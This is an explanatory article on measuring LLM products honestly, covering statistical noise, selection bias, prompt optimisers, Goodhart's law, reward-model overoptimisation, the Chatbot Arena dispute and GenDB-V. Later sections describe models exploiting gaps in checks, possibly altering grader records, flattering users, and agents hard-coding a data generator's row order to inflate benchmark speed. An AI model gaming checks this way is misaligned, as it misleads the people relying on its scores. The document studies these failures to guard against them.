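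Scoring a model again without the faulty tasks can change its result considerably. Suppose a model passes 400 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, including 31 of the 82 that OpenAI's reviewers found faulty. Its score is 80% on the full set and 88% on the other 418 tasks. The higher score excludes the 31 passes that look most like memorisation, though some of the remaining 369 may also be memorised.

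AI companies already disclose some of this information. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have both added footnotes about memorisation to their coding scores. OpenAI has also reported a score of 73.1% for GPT-5.5 on Expert-SWE, a private benchmark, without describing what the benchmark contains. The footnotes and the score are of little use to readers.

Scale AI's engineers spent 404 hours, or about ten weeks of one person's time, which is little for a benchmark that influences major purchases and release decisions. A stronger objection than the time required is that publishing the details could make contamination worse. If OpenAI listed every function name that the hidden tests require, the list could end up in training data. Publishers could instead name the type of fault in each task without giving the missing detail. For a private benchmark, they could let an outside reviewer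 inspect a sample.

The proposal also needs a rule about which cases to audit. Suppose two versions of the shop's assistant each pass 80 of 100 cases but fail different ones. The team reviews only version A's failures, finds 8 broken cases and removes them. Version A now scores 87% and version B 78%, but the team has learned nothing about which is better, because version B's unreviewed failures might contain just as many broken cases.

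Scale AI's audit could have favored Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, because it used their failures to find suspect tasks, but any advantage was probably small. Claude Opus 5 came first on the repaired benchmark, but Kimi K3, whose failures were not used in the search, scored 97.5%, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol at 95.5%.

With this addition, the rule is good, and the shop can follow it by adding a few columns to its test-case spreadsheet for who wrote the reference solution, who last reviewed the case and what they found. The team reviews the failures of both versions together, along with a random sample of cases that both passed, and decides which cases to exclude before recalculating either score.

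## Telling a real gain from noise and repeated selection

Suppose the online shop's repaired suite has 200 sound test cases. The current assistant passes 160 of them, or 80%. An engineer rewrites the prompt, and the new version passes 168, or 84%. The new prompt may be better, or it may have scored higher on these cases by chance. Chance becomes a much more likely explanation if the engineer tried 20 prompts and kept the one with the highest score.

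### The margin of error of a pass rate

The 200 cases are a sample of all the conversations the assistant might have, and a different sample would give a slightly different score. The standard error is the typical distance between a sample's score and the true rate. For a pass rate *p* on *n* independent cases,

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

If an assistant passes 80% of 200 cases, the standard error of its score is 2.8 points. A score falls within two standard errors of the true rate about 95% of the time, so the assistant's true pass rate is probably between 74% and 86%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many cases.

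The simplest way to compare two versions is to treat their scores as if they came from separate samples. The standard error of the difference is then √(2.8² + 2.6²), or 3.8 points. Two equally good versions would differ by four points or more about 30% of the time, so by this calculation the engineer has little evidence of a real improvement.

### Comparing two versions on the same cases

Both versions answered the same 200 cases, so the team can compare them case by case.

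| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version passes** | 154 | 6 |
| **Old version fails** | 14 | 26 |

The new prompt fixed 14 cases and broke 6. The results of the other 180 didn't change, so they don't help show which version is better. If the versions were equally good, each changed case would be as likely to be a fix as a break, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as 14 to 6, in either direction, would be about 0.12. This is the p-value from an exact McNemar test. It is above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the result isn't statistically significant. A split of 15 to 5 would have been, with a p-value of 0.04.

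The standard error of the paired difference is

√((share of cases that changed − gain²) ÷ *n*) = √((0.10 − 0.04²) ÷ 200)

or 2.2 points, much less than 3.8. Pairing therefore saves a lot of work. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true four-point gain, the shop would need about 480 shared cases if a tenth of them change, compared with about 1,440 for each version if it used separate samples.

The size of the gain alone doesn't determine how strong the evidence is. Eight fixes and no breaks would also raise the score by four points, with a p-value of 0.008. With 54 fixes and 46 breaks, the gain would be the same but the p-value would be about 0.5. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) counted fixes and breaks separately for prompts rewritten by a program. On a test of US hearsay law, one rewritten prompt fixed 8 of the 49 cases and broke 9. The score fell by one case, although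 more than a third of the outcomes changed.

The shop's new prompt may still be useful despite the p-value of 0.12. The best estimate is a gain of four points, with a plausible range from a tiny loss to a gain of about eight. If the prompt costs nothing extra and the six broken cases are minor, the shop could reasonably keep it. If it doubled the cost of each conversation, the managers should ask for more evidence.

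### Related cases and repeated trials

These formulas assume that the cases are independent. Suppose the shop instead built its suite by taking 50 orders and writing four customer messages about each. An assistant that misreads an order will probably fail all four. If the four always passed or failed together, the suite would really contain 50 cases, and the standard error at 80% would be 5.7 points. In general, the team should multiply the simple standard error by

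√(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

where *m* is the number of cases in each group and *r* is the correlation between results in the same group. With four messages per order and a correlation of 0.5, the standard error is 4.5 points. The team can avoid estimating the correlation by averaging the results for each order and treating the 50 averages as the data. Evan Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that allowing for groups can more than triple the standard error on some popular benchmarks.

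Running each case several times reduces the noise from variation between runs of the same case. Suppose the 200 cases are independent again, and 70% of them always pass, 10% always fail and 20% pass half the time. About 20 verdicts would differ between two runs of the old version, as many as changed with the new prompt. Four trials per case would reduce the standard error of the score only from 2.8 points to 2.5. An analyst who treated the 800 trials as 800 separate cases would get 1.4, which is too low, because repeating a case provides no information about orders that aren't in the suite.

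Repeats help much more when the team compares two versions, because both face the same easy and hard cases. If both versions have the same chance of passing each case, running four trials per case instead of one halves the standard error of the difference, from 2.2 points to 1.1. The shop should probably try this before paying for more cases to be written. But the trials have to be independent. Anthropic warns that a shared problem, such as too little memory, can make several trials fail together, which makes the results an unreliable measure of the agent.

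### One success or every success

A team that runs each case several times can report two measures besides the average: pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* trials succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all of them do. In Anthropic's example, an agent that succeeds 75% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three trials and a 42% chance of succeeding in all three.

A team can't work out either measure from the average pass rate of a suite. Both of these assistants score 80% on a single trial:

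| | Passes every case 80% of the time | Always passes 70% of cases, passes 20% half the time, never passes 10% |
|---|---|---|
| pass@4 | 99.8% | 88.8% |
| pass^4 | 41.0% | 71.3% |

The first assistant can handle every request, but not reliably. The second handles most requests reliably and consistently fails on a few, which the shop could pass to staff. The team has to calculate each measure for each case and then average the results.

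For the shop, pass^k matters more than pass@k. Customers who ask the same refund question should get the same correct answer, and the assistant can't make several attempts at a refund and keep only the correct one. A high pass@k is useful when one good attempt is enough and somebody can tell which attempt is good. For example, a programmer can run tests on five proposed fixes and use one that works.

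Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how much that second condition matters in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*. Three models solved, on average, about 68% of the command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1 in one attempt. They solved 82.0% with five attempts and the benchmark's own tests to pick out a success, but only 72.3% when they had to choose among their own five attempts without the tests. A product that can't recognise its good answers will get little of the benefit that pass@k suggests.

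### Choosing the luckiest version

Now suppose the engineer writes 20 prompts that are all equally good, with a true pass rate of 80%. Each score has an independent error of 2.8 points. The highest of 20 random draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, and

1.87 × 2.8 ≈ 5.3

so the best prompt will appear to score about 85.3%. The engineer has found nothing, but the score has risen by more than it did in the first example. With four prompts the expected illusion is 2.9 points, and with 100 it is 7.1. Researchers call this the winner's curse. It is a form of overfitting that needs no memorised answers, and it can happen with a flawless grader.

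The errors are smaller if all the prompts are tested on the same cases. A sample with too many hard disputed charges then lowers every score, so only luck specific to one prompt can put it ahead of equally good ones. With the mix of reliable and unreliable cases described above, that part of the error is about 1.6 points, so the highest-scoring of 20 equally good prompts would score about 3 points too high. Real prompts also differ in which cases they tend to fail, which would put the overestimate somewhere between 3 and 5.3 points.

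Teams more often test one edit at a time and keep each one that raises the score. This creates a bias even with only one candidate. Suppose an edit makes the assistant 2.2 points worse and the comparison has a standard error of 2.2 points. The score will still rise about 16% of the time, and the team will keep the edit. In those cases, the measured gain will average about 1.2 points.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured this effect in small Qwen models that rewrote their own instructions. In each round, a model wrote four new versions, and the program kept the best one if it beat the current version on a fixed set of cases. The tasks included classifying questions, sorting bank customers' queries and solving maths problems. Hu and Tang then scored the final instructions on 600 cases not used for selection. Scores on the selection cases were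 13 to 20 points too high when there were 16 of them, and 1 to 5 points too high when there were 256. On the bank queries, runs with 16 selection cases showed an average gain of 12.5 points on those cases, but accuracy on the unseen cases fell by 0.6 points.

Public leaderboards have the same problem, because the model in first place is usually there partly through luck. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated the effect by repeatedly drawing random sets of tasks from a benchmark, ranking the models on each set, and comparing the winner's score on that set with its score on the whole benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, they estimated that the two tied leaders' score of 79.2% was 0.9 points too high. The top score on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated excess in the top score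 ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. Keeping the benchmark private wouldn't help, since this luck doesn't depend on anyone having seen the questions.

### Held-out sets and the Ladder

The standard defence is to split the cases, as the shop did for its model judge, into a development set for choosing a prompt and a held-out set for checking the choice. If the best of the 20 equal prompts scores 85.3% on the development set, it should score about 80% on the held-out set, give or take 2.8 points. The team should also run the old prompt on the held-out cases to make a paired comparison.

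Related cases have to stay on the same side of the split. If two messages about one order are separated, a prompt that suits that order will score higher on both sides. The team also has to limit how often it looks at the held-out results. If it checks all 20 prompts there and picks the best, it is using the held-out set as a second development set.

Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, proposed a way to allow many checks without giving away much information. They had machine-learning competitions in mind, where entrants submit again and again to a leaderboard scored on hidden answers. On an ordinary leaderboard, an entrant can submit random guesses, keep the sets that happen to score well and combine them by majority vote. The score rises even though the entrant has learned nothing except some of the hidden answers. The Ladder prevents most of this by hiding small changes:

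1. Choose a step size, such as two points, and record the first version's score as the best so far.
2. Score each new version on the hidden cases without showing anyone the result.
3. If it beats the recorded best by more than the step, round its score to the nearest multiple of the step, publish it and record it as the new best.
4. Otherwise, publish the old best score again.

Suppose the recorded best score is 80%. If a new version scores 70% or 81.5%, the team is shown "80%". If it scores 84%, the team is shown "84%". The team can't build on small lucky gains because it never sees them. Blum and Hardt proved that the error in the recorded best score grows only very slowly with the number of submissions.

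The shop shouldn't rely on that proof, however. The guaranteed error shrinks roughly with the cube root of the number of cases, so it is very loose for a suite of 200. A two-point step is also smaller than the ordinary error of such a suite. Blum and Hardt offer another version of the method that sets the step from the standard error of the paired difference. In the shop's first example that step would be 2.2 points, so the four-point gain would appear on the board, but a real one-point improvement would not.

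A simpler remedy is to use fresh cases, which the shop can draw from its steady supply of new conversations. After each major release, it can move the old held-out cases into the development set and label a new sample. Even a small sample helps. When Hu and Tang scored the first and last instructions on 64 unused cases, the average bias in the reported gain disappeared, and the typical error fell from 15.5 points to 5.7. That error is still too large to detect a gain of a few points, which would take a few hundred cases.

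In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Yang Xu, Jiefu Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose a way to get more from a limited number of fresh cases. After tuning ends, they freeze a shortlist of prompts and split the fresh cases in two many times. In each split, they use one part to set the weight of each prompt and the other to score the weighted result. A case can be used for both weighting and scoring, but never in the same split. The average score over all the splits estimates how well the selection rule performs on new cases, which is not quite the same as the quality of one chosen prompt.

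Hu and Tang found that rejecting every edit that fails a significance test could do harm. They compared this strict rule with a simple one that keeps whatever scores higher. On the question-classification task, the strict rule ended 7.4 points below the simple one with one model and 12.3 points below it with another. Small sets of cases rarely give strong evidence, so the strict rule rejected real improvements along with false ones. Two more sophisticated rules also failed to beat the simple one overall. A team can therefore choose edits on weak evidence during development, as long as it uses other cases to measure how much the product has improved.

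### Old benchmarks and their replications

For years, thousands of researchers tested their models on the same public images and published the ones that did best. By these standards, that should have made the most famous benchmarks in machine learning useless. Several groups have since checked how much damage it did.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for the image benchmarks ImageNet and CIFAR-10, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy dropped by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. But models that did better on the old test sets also tended to do better on the new ones, and each point of improvement on an old set corresponded to more than a point on the new one. If the improvements had come from repeated selection, they should have shrunk on new images. Recht and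 colleagues concluded that accuracy probably dropped because the new images were slightly harder.

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) studied more than 100 competitions on Kaggle. Entrants could check their scores against one set of answers throughout a competition, but a separate set, used only once, decided the final ranking. The two sets of scores mostly agreed, and the paper found little evidence of serious overfitting.

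Test set size explains part of this. Researchers usually tested ImageNet models on 50,000 images, where the standard error at 80% accuracy is only 0.18 points. The best of 1,000 equally good models would score about 0.6 points above its true accuracy, even if the models' errors were independent. A product team with 200 cases would see much larger errors from both noise and selection.

Results for language models were more mixed. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Hugh Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested models on GSM1k, a set of new problems that people wrote to match the maths benchmark GSM8K. Some models lost up to 8% in accuracy, and several model families did worse at almost every size, but the leading models showed little or no drop. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K's questions tended to lose more, which suggests that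 memorised questions, and not only selection, had inflated the old scores.

In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt considers model rankings, rather than scores, the main scientific product of benchmarks. Accuracy figures don't carry over from one dataset to another, even when the datasets are similar, but the ranking of models often does. For example, rankings on CIFAR-10 largely agree with rankings on ImageNet. Researchers also built ImageNot from messy web images, matching ImageNet in size but making the dataset as different as they could otherwise. When they trained the main ImageNet-era models on it from scratch, they got the same ranking.

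The argument is convincing for image models that trained on the same data and differed by clear margins, but weaker for close competitors. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues found that SWE-bench Verified couldn't settle the order of a leading group of 13 among its 173 entries. The two leaders each had only about a 30% chance of staying first when the researchers drew new samples of tasks. A benchmark that separates strong models from weak ones can therefore still be a poor guide to which of the top five to buy.

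Language models are also hard to compare because their developers choose different training data. A developer who knows that customers will look at scores on multiple-choice exams or maths problems can include more material of that kind in training. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. It differs from contamination because the model needn't have seen any of the test questions. Newer models beat older ones trained with similar amounts of compute on the exam benchmark MMLU and the maths benchmark GSM8K, but this advantage largely disappeared when the researchers gave every model the same extra training on relevant tasks before testing it.

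Hardt compares this to choosing between a worse student who prepared for the exam and a better student who didn't. The shop might sensibly choose the prepared model if it practiced the shop's kind of work, since the shop wants a model that can handle refunds now. But if the shop plans to train the model further on its own conversations, it should give each candidate the same training before comparing them, because the model that scores lower now may score higher after training.

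Benchmarks that combine many tasks into one ranking are even less stable. According to Hardt, adding weak models to some popular multi-task benchmarks can change the order of the strongest models, and rankings are more sensitive to such irrelevant changes when the tasks are more varied.

### Automatic optimisers

Repeated selection is now a more urgent problem for product teams because programs can try far more prompts than an engineer could. One such program, GEPA, runs a prompt on some cases, has a language model read the failures and write a revision, and returns the candidate that scored best on a validation set, which stays the same throughout the search.

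Hu and Tang ran GEPA with validation sets of different sizes. With 16 cases, the reported gain on question classification was 38.8 points, but the gain on unseen cases was only 19.2. On the bank queries, the reported gain was 18.8 points and the real gain was 1.2. With 256 cases, the reported and real gains differed by less than 3 points. The larger set still didn't lead to better prompts, because the smaller one allowed GEPA to make about ten times as many revisions for the same cost. MIPROv2, an optimiser that searches a fixed pool of instructions, did benefit from more cases. Its real gain on question classification was 11.4 points with 256 cases and 5.8 with 16.

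Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a larger test on a more realistic product. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, they used GEPA to improve an agent that writes reports with citations. The agent's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.202 on the 24 validation questions. It rose by 0.079 (95% interval: 0.051 to 0.107) on 500 questions about topics outside GEPA's optimization data. The agent improved on 166 of those topics and got worse on 80, so the gain doesn't depend on a few topics with many questions.

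Lumer and colleagues attribute the gap between the winning prompt's validation gain and its real gain to selection on a small set with a noisy judge. In three separate runs, the gap ranged from 0.034 to 0.160, which fits that explanation. Memorised answers made up nearly half the winning prompt, but they don't seem to explain the gap, because the prompt gained only 0.090 on the questions those answers came from. Deleting them would therefore shorten the prompt without making the validation score reliable.

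A team can use held-out cases to check whether a gain is real only if the optimiser never sees them. Mitra and Mahmud found average gains of 7.9 points on validation cases and 5.2 on test cases across 17 optimised prompts. In another experiment, accuracy on the test examples was 95.3% when they gave the optimiser those examples and 73.4% when they withheld them.

Some programs rewrite an agent's harness, meaning the prompts, tools and control code around the model. Wang and colleagues used 45 Terminal-Bench tasks to improve a harness, 10 to choose the best version and 34 to test it. The average score of three models on the test tasks was 63.2% both before and after the changes. With only 34 tasks, a real gain of a few points could have gone unnoticed. On the video games of ARC-AGI-3, the same researchers raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 43.3 to 77.5 by letting it revise its harness while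 playing. That gain is useful if the agent will keep playing the same game, but it isn't evidence that the revised harness would help with another one.

*Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi, 2026) reported that the optimiser GEPA made an agent worse. GEPA raised the agent's pass rate on the 12 tasks it could use from 62.5% to 70.8%. On those tasks plus 10 new ones, the optimised agent scored 54.5%, while the original scored 56.8%. The researchers ran each task only twice, so the difference is one trial out of 44, which is not clear evidence of overfitting. On the new tasks alone, the scores imply that the optimised agent passed 7 of 20 trials and the original passed 10, which could also be chance. The researchers work for a company whose own optimiser came first in the comparison.

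The prompts and code these programs produced are more informative than their pass rates. GEPA's prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 in the first round, and much of the added text was lessons about individual tasks. A rival program, Meta Harness, made general repairs, such as detecting more reliably when a command had finished, and its agent passed 68.2% of trials on the 22 tasks. *Meta-Harness* (2026), which introduced that program, also reports that its harnesses worked on new datasets and with models it hadn't used during the search. Automatic optimisation can produce improvements that carry over to new data and models, and reading the edits gives a team some idea of which ones will.

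The candidate with the highest validation score isn't always the best choice either. *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026) describes an agent that passed over its best-scoring prompt for a maths test and submitted a new one without the additions it had identified as overfitting. The new prompt scored 52.0% on 150 test questions and the old one 49.3%, a difference of only four questions.

A more systematic approach is to test each edit on varied work. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) describes a program that draws every training batch from five benchmarks in different fields, so that an edit can't succeed by improving results on just one. The shop can do this on a smaller scale by including order-status questions, refunds and disputed charges in every batch its optimiser uses. It can also keep some customers' conversations out of every batch.

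## How optimisation exploits a measure

When a team picks the highest-scoring of 20 equally good prompts, its extra points come from luck and disappear on new cases. A more serious problem is a score that rises on every new case while the online shop's customers get worse service. The team can't detect this with held-out cases, because the new version is better at what the suite measures.

### Four ways a measure fails

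*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides failures of this kind into four types. One type, regressional failure, is selection on noise, as with the 20 prompts.

Extremal failure happens when a relationship that holds for ordinary cases breaks down at the extremes. Suppose the shop's replies have always been between 20 and 120 words long, and customers liked the longer ones because they explained more. An optimiser that selects for length could produce 600-word replies that nobody reads. This failure is harder to anticipate than noise because the team has no data on replies that long. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares it to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation.

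In causal failure, the measure and the goal are correlated, but changing one doesn't change the other. Short conversations at the shop tend to go well because easy problems are quick to solve. If the team rewards short conversations, the assistant may learn to end them early, leaving customers with disputed charges without an answer.

Adversarial failure requires somebody with a different goal. If the shop pays an outside developer for every point gained on the suite, the developer could put the answers to the test cases in the prompt.

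A model in training can exploit a gap in the checks without anybody intending it, because training reinforces whatever earned a reward. Some exploits satisfy a check without doing the work it is meant to verify. Others appeal to a judge's tastes, as when confident wording made a worse version of the shop's assistant look better. A model with enough access might also alter the records that the grader reads, so the shop should deny it access to them.

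### Measured and unmeasured work

Economists studied a similar problem long before language models. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) opens with a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect pupils' curiosity, creative thinking, and speaking and writing skills, which the tests didn't measure.

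In the model, a worker divides effort between two tasks, and the employer can measure the results of only one. Pay is a fixed wage plus a bonus for each unit of measured output. The worker's cost depends only on total effort, and the worker is happy to do a certain amount for the fixed wage alone. The argument then has three steps:

1. Without a bonus, the worker doesn't mind how the effort is divided and will follow the employer's wishes.
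2. With any bonus, an hour on the measured task pays more than an hour on the unmeasured one, so the worker stops doing the unmeasured task.
3. If the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, the employer does best to pay no bonus at all.

Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why home renovation contracts rarely reward finishing on time, though contracts for commercial buildings often do. Commercial buyers can specify and check quality, but homeowners have trouble measuring courtesy or attention to detail, which a bonus for speed would put at risk.

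The result holds only if the tasks compete for effort. If work on one makes the other easier, there is more reason to reward the measured task. For example, teaching the shop's assistant to look up an order before replying might make its refunds more accurate and its explanations clearer. A suite that tests only refunds would then do little harm.

A prompt doesn't want a bonus, but the engineers who edit it have limited time, and a suite directs that time much as a bonus would. Suppose they have ten days a month to improve the assistant. They spend *c* days on correctness and *k* days on clarity, and each extra day on either adds less than the one before:

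true quality = √*c* + √*k*

The suite tests only correctness, so the score is √*c*.

| | Days on correctness | Days on clarity | Score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the suite | 2 | 5 | 1.41 | 3.65 |
| After the first improvements | 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| With the score at its maximum | 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

Before the suite existed, the engineers wasted three of their ten days each month on changes that improved neither correctness nor clarity, because nobody had defined what they were trying to improve. With the suite in place, they spend those three days on correctness, and quality rises along with the score. After that, they can spend more time on correctness only by spending less on clarity. The score keeps rising, but quality ends up lower than it was before the suite.

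Most of the harm comes from the later moves. Moving the first day from clarity to correctness raises the score by 0.21 and lowers quality by only 0.02, while moving the last day raises the score by 0.16 and lowers quality by 0.84. A team that checked with customers after the first move would probably find nothing wrong and conclude that the suite was safe to optimise.

### Over-optimising a reward model

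Researchers have measured a similar rise and fall in language models. Developers train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of replies, so that it predicts which replies people will prefer. They then use its predictions as the reward when they train another model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) examines how far this training can go before the results get worse.

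Collecting enough human verdicts would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels and optimised a language model against each one. They used either reinforcement learning or best-of-*n* sampling, which generates *n* replies and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. The gold model then scored the resulting replies.

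As optimisation went on, the gold score first rose and then fell, even as the small reward model's own score continued to climb. Let *d* be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far the optimised model's output has moved from the original's. The gold scores fitted these formulas:

best-of-*n*: gold score = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

reinforcement learning: gold score = *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*)

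Here *α* determines the early gain and *β* the later loss. With best-of-*n*, the gold score peaks at *d* = *α*/2*β*, and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using results up to *n* = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000.

Larger reward models and more labels helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A common safeguard, a penalty for moving away from the original model, had the same effect as stopping early. It didn't improve the gold score at any given distance from that model, though this may depend on the training settings. Gao and colleagues also calculated that retraining the reward model on fresh human choices along the way should reduce the later loss, but they didn't test this.

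*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* attributes the fall in gold-model scores mainly to extremal failure. Adversarial failure wasn't expected, because the models tested, from the GPT-3 series, were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. The exact curves are therefore mostly of historical interest, and the gold model is only a stand-in for human judgement, but later work has found over-optimisation under other conditions.

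Some newer methods train a model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods over-optimise too. GPT-4 judged how often the model's answers beat human ones, and the reinforcement-learning formula fitted those results well. Correcting for the length of answers didn't solve the problem and may have made it worse.

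In September 2026, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) added the amount of training data to the picture. With *M* human-style comparisons and a KL divergence of *K*, performance grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log *M*, *K*)

More optimisation therefore helps until *K* reaches roughly log *M*. After that, only more data helps, and it helps slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log *M*, which raises the ceiling by about 41%. The formula closely fitted experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model.

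This law levels off, while the 2022 curves fall. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that over-optimising a measure can be useless or harmful, depending on how often the measure is wildly wrong. For the shop, a judge that is always off by a few points will mostly waste the engineers' time. A judge that occasionally gives full marks to a terrible reply is more dangerous, because a strong optimiser will find such replies and produce more of them.

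### The Chatbot Arena dispute

On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, visitors ask a question, see replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings. Visitors can ask anything, so the ratings should be harder to game than scores on a fixed list of questions.

In April 2025, Meta announced its Llama 4 models. Its launch text, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, advertised a rating of 1417 on the site then called LMArena for an "experimental chat version" of one model, Maverick. Meta released a different version to the public. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's comparisons, in which it wrote longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised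 for human preference. When the site ranked the public version, it came 32nd, according to Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

In Meta's defence, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the company had labelled the model experimental and that the rules didn't specifically forbid customised versions. But Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, The Decoder reported.

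Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, an audit of Chatbot Arena based on 2 million votes. They found that a few companies had privately tested many unreleased models there and could choose to publish only the best result. Meta had tested 27 in the month before Llama 4. To see how much this could help, they submitted two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies got ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model got 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

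The paper gives inconsistent estimates of the likely advantage. In one passage, testing 10 variants adds about 100 points, while in another, testing 20 adds about 50. Arena replied that these figures came from a simulation with an arbitrary spread of scores. In its own analysis, Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive.

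Arena also objected that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped. They did, but a company that publishes only its best result benefits from this kind of random difference. The margins were about 21 points either way. If these are the usual 95% margins, luck alone would make the best of 27 identical models appear about 21 points too high. That is closer to Arena's estimate than to 100 points, but still enough to move a model past several competitors.

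The two sides also disagree about the value of Arena's data. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a model, taking 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples from Arena. On ArenaHard, a set of questions drawn from the site, the versions beat a rival model 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the time. Their scores on the exam benchmark MMLU fell slightly, so the training improved their answers to Arena's kind of question without making them better in general. Arena points out that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and a model judge, so the experiment doesn't measure success with live voters. But in the researchers' sample of live questions, 7.3% of those from December 2024 came up again, word for word, in January.

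Both sides have commercial interests. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise, and Arena says in its *FAQ* that it earns money by selling evaluations to customers including model developers. Arena says that any developer may test as many variants as its capacity allows, under a policy that has been public since March 2024. The researchers wanted Arena to limit private variants and require every score to be published. Willison was disappointed that Arena's first public response did not address the main complaint, that companies could test dozens of models and publish only the highest score.

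The rules Arena published in April 2026 still let developers test several variants in private, but the score of a model tested before release stays marked as preliminary until enough new votes come in. Like fresh test cases, the new votes correct for luck, but not for tailoring a model to voters' tastes. Voters probably preferred the experimental Maverick, and more votes would only have confirmed that. Optimising for approval can also make a model flatter people, as an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o did in 2025.

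Outsiders usually can't tell how many variants a company discarded. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) therefore calculate how many there could be with a published lead still convincing. They compared 394 pairs of neighbouring models on a different ranking, the Open LLM Leaderboard. In 391 of them, the higher model's lead was too small to be convincing even if its developer had tested only one version. The top model's lead was one of the three exceptions. By their simplest method, it would still be convincing with 13 to 17 hidden variants, depending on how similar the variants were, but not with the 27 that Meta tested on Chatbot Arena.

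### AI agents and a database benchmark

TPC-H is a benchmark for database software that runs 22 queries on invented business records, which a standard program generates. In November 2026, Thomas Neumann, who helps build the database engine Umbra, examined GenDB-V, a system in which AI agents write an engine for a particular set of data and queries. Its developers had reported that it was 22 to 61 times as fast as Umbra and another engine, DuckDB.

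In Database Architects' *Next-Level Benchmarking Overfitting* (2026), Neumann first checks whether such speeds are possible. The queries read about 15 gigabytes, and the test machine's memory delivers 54 gigabytes a second, so reading the data takes about 280 milliseconds. Umbra runs all the queries in about 540 milliseconds. An engine that processes the queries in the usual way could therefore be about twice as fast as Umbra, perhaps a little more with better compression. GenDB-V's agents had avoided most of the work by preparing data structures for each query in advance.

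GenDB-V's mode without this preparation was about three times as fast as the other engines. For this mode, the agents had written the data generator's numbering rules into the code. The generator always puts customer *k* in row *k* − 1, for example, and numbers orders by a similar formula, so the engine could go straight to the right row instead of searching for it. The code checks each guess and switches to a very slow general method if the guess is wrong, which never happens with data from the official generator. Neumann warns that in a real database, deleting a single row could trigger the slow method.

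GenDB-V's developers had mathematically proved that the engine gives correct answers for any data in the same format. The proof is still valid, but it doesn't cover speed, which the benchmark measured.

Jiale Lao, one of the developers, replied in the comments that GenDB-V is meant to be specialised for one customer's data and queries. But Lao agreed that guessing the generator's row order was unfair and promised to restrict the agents to properties that the storage system creates or the customer declares. The shop can make the same distinction. Its assistant should be specialised for the shop's refund policy, but it should not rely on the mock database always listing the duplicate charge second.

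### Remedies and their weaknesses

The most direct remedy for a narrow suite is to measure more of what matters. In the ten-day example, suppose the team adds a test of clarity but gives it half the weight it deserves. The new score is highest when the team spends eight days on correctness and two on clarity, which gives a true quality of 4.24. That is close to the maximum of 4.47, so even a rough measure of a missing quality can be worth adding.

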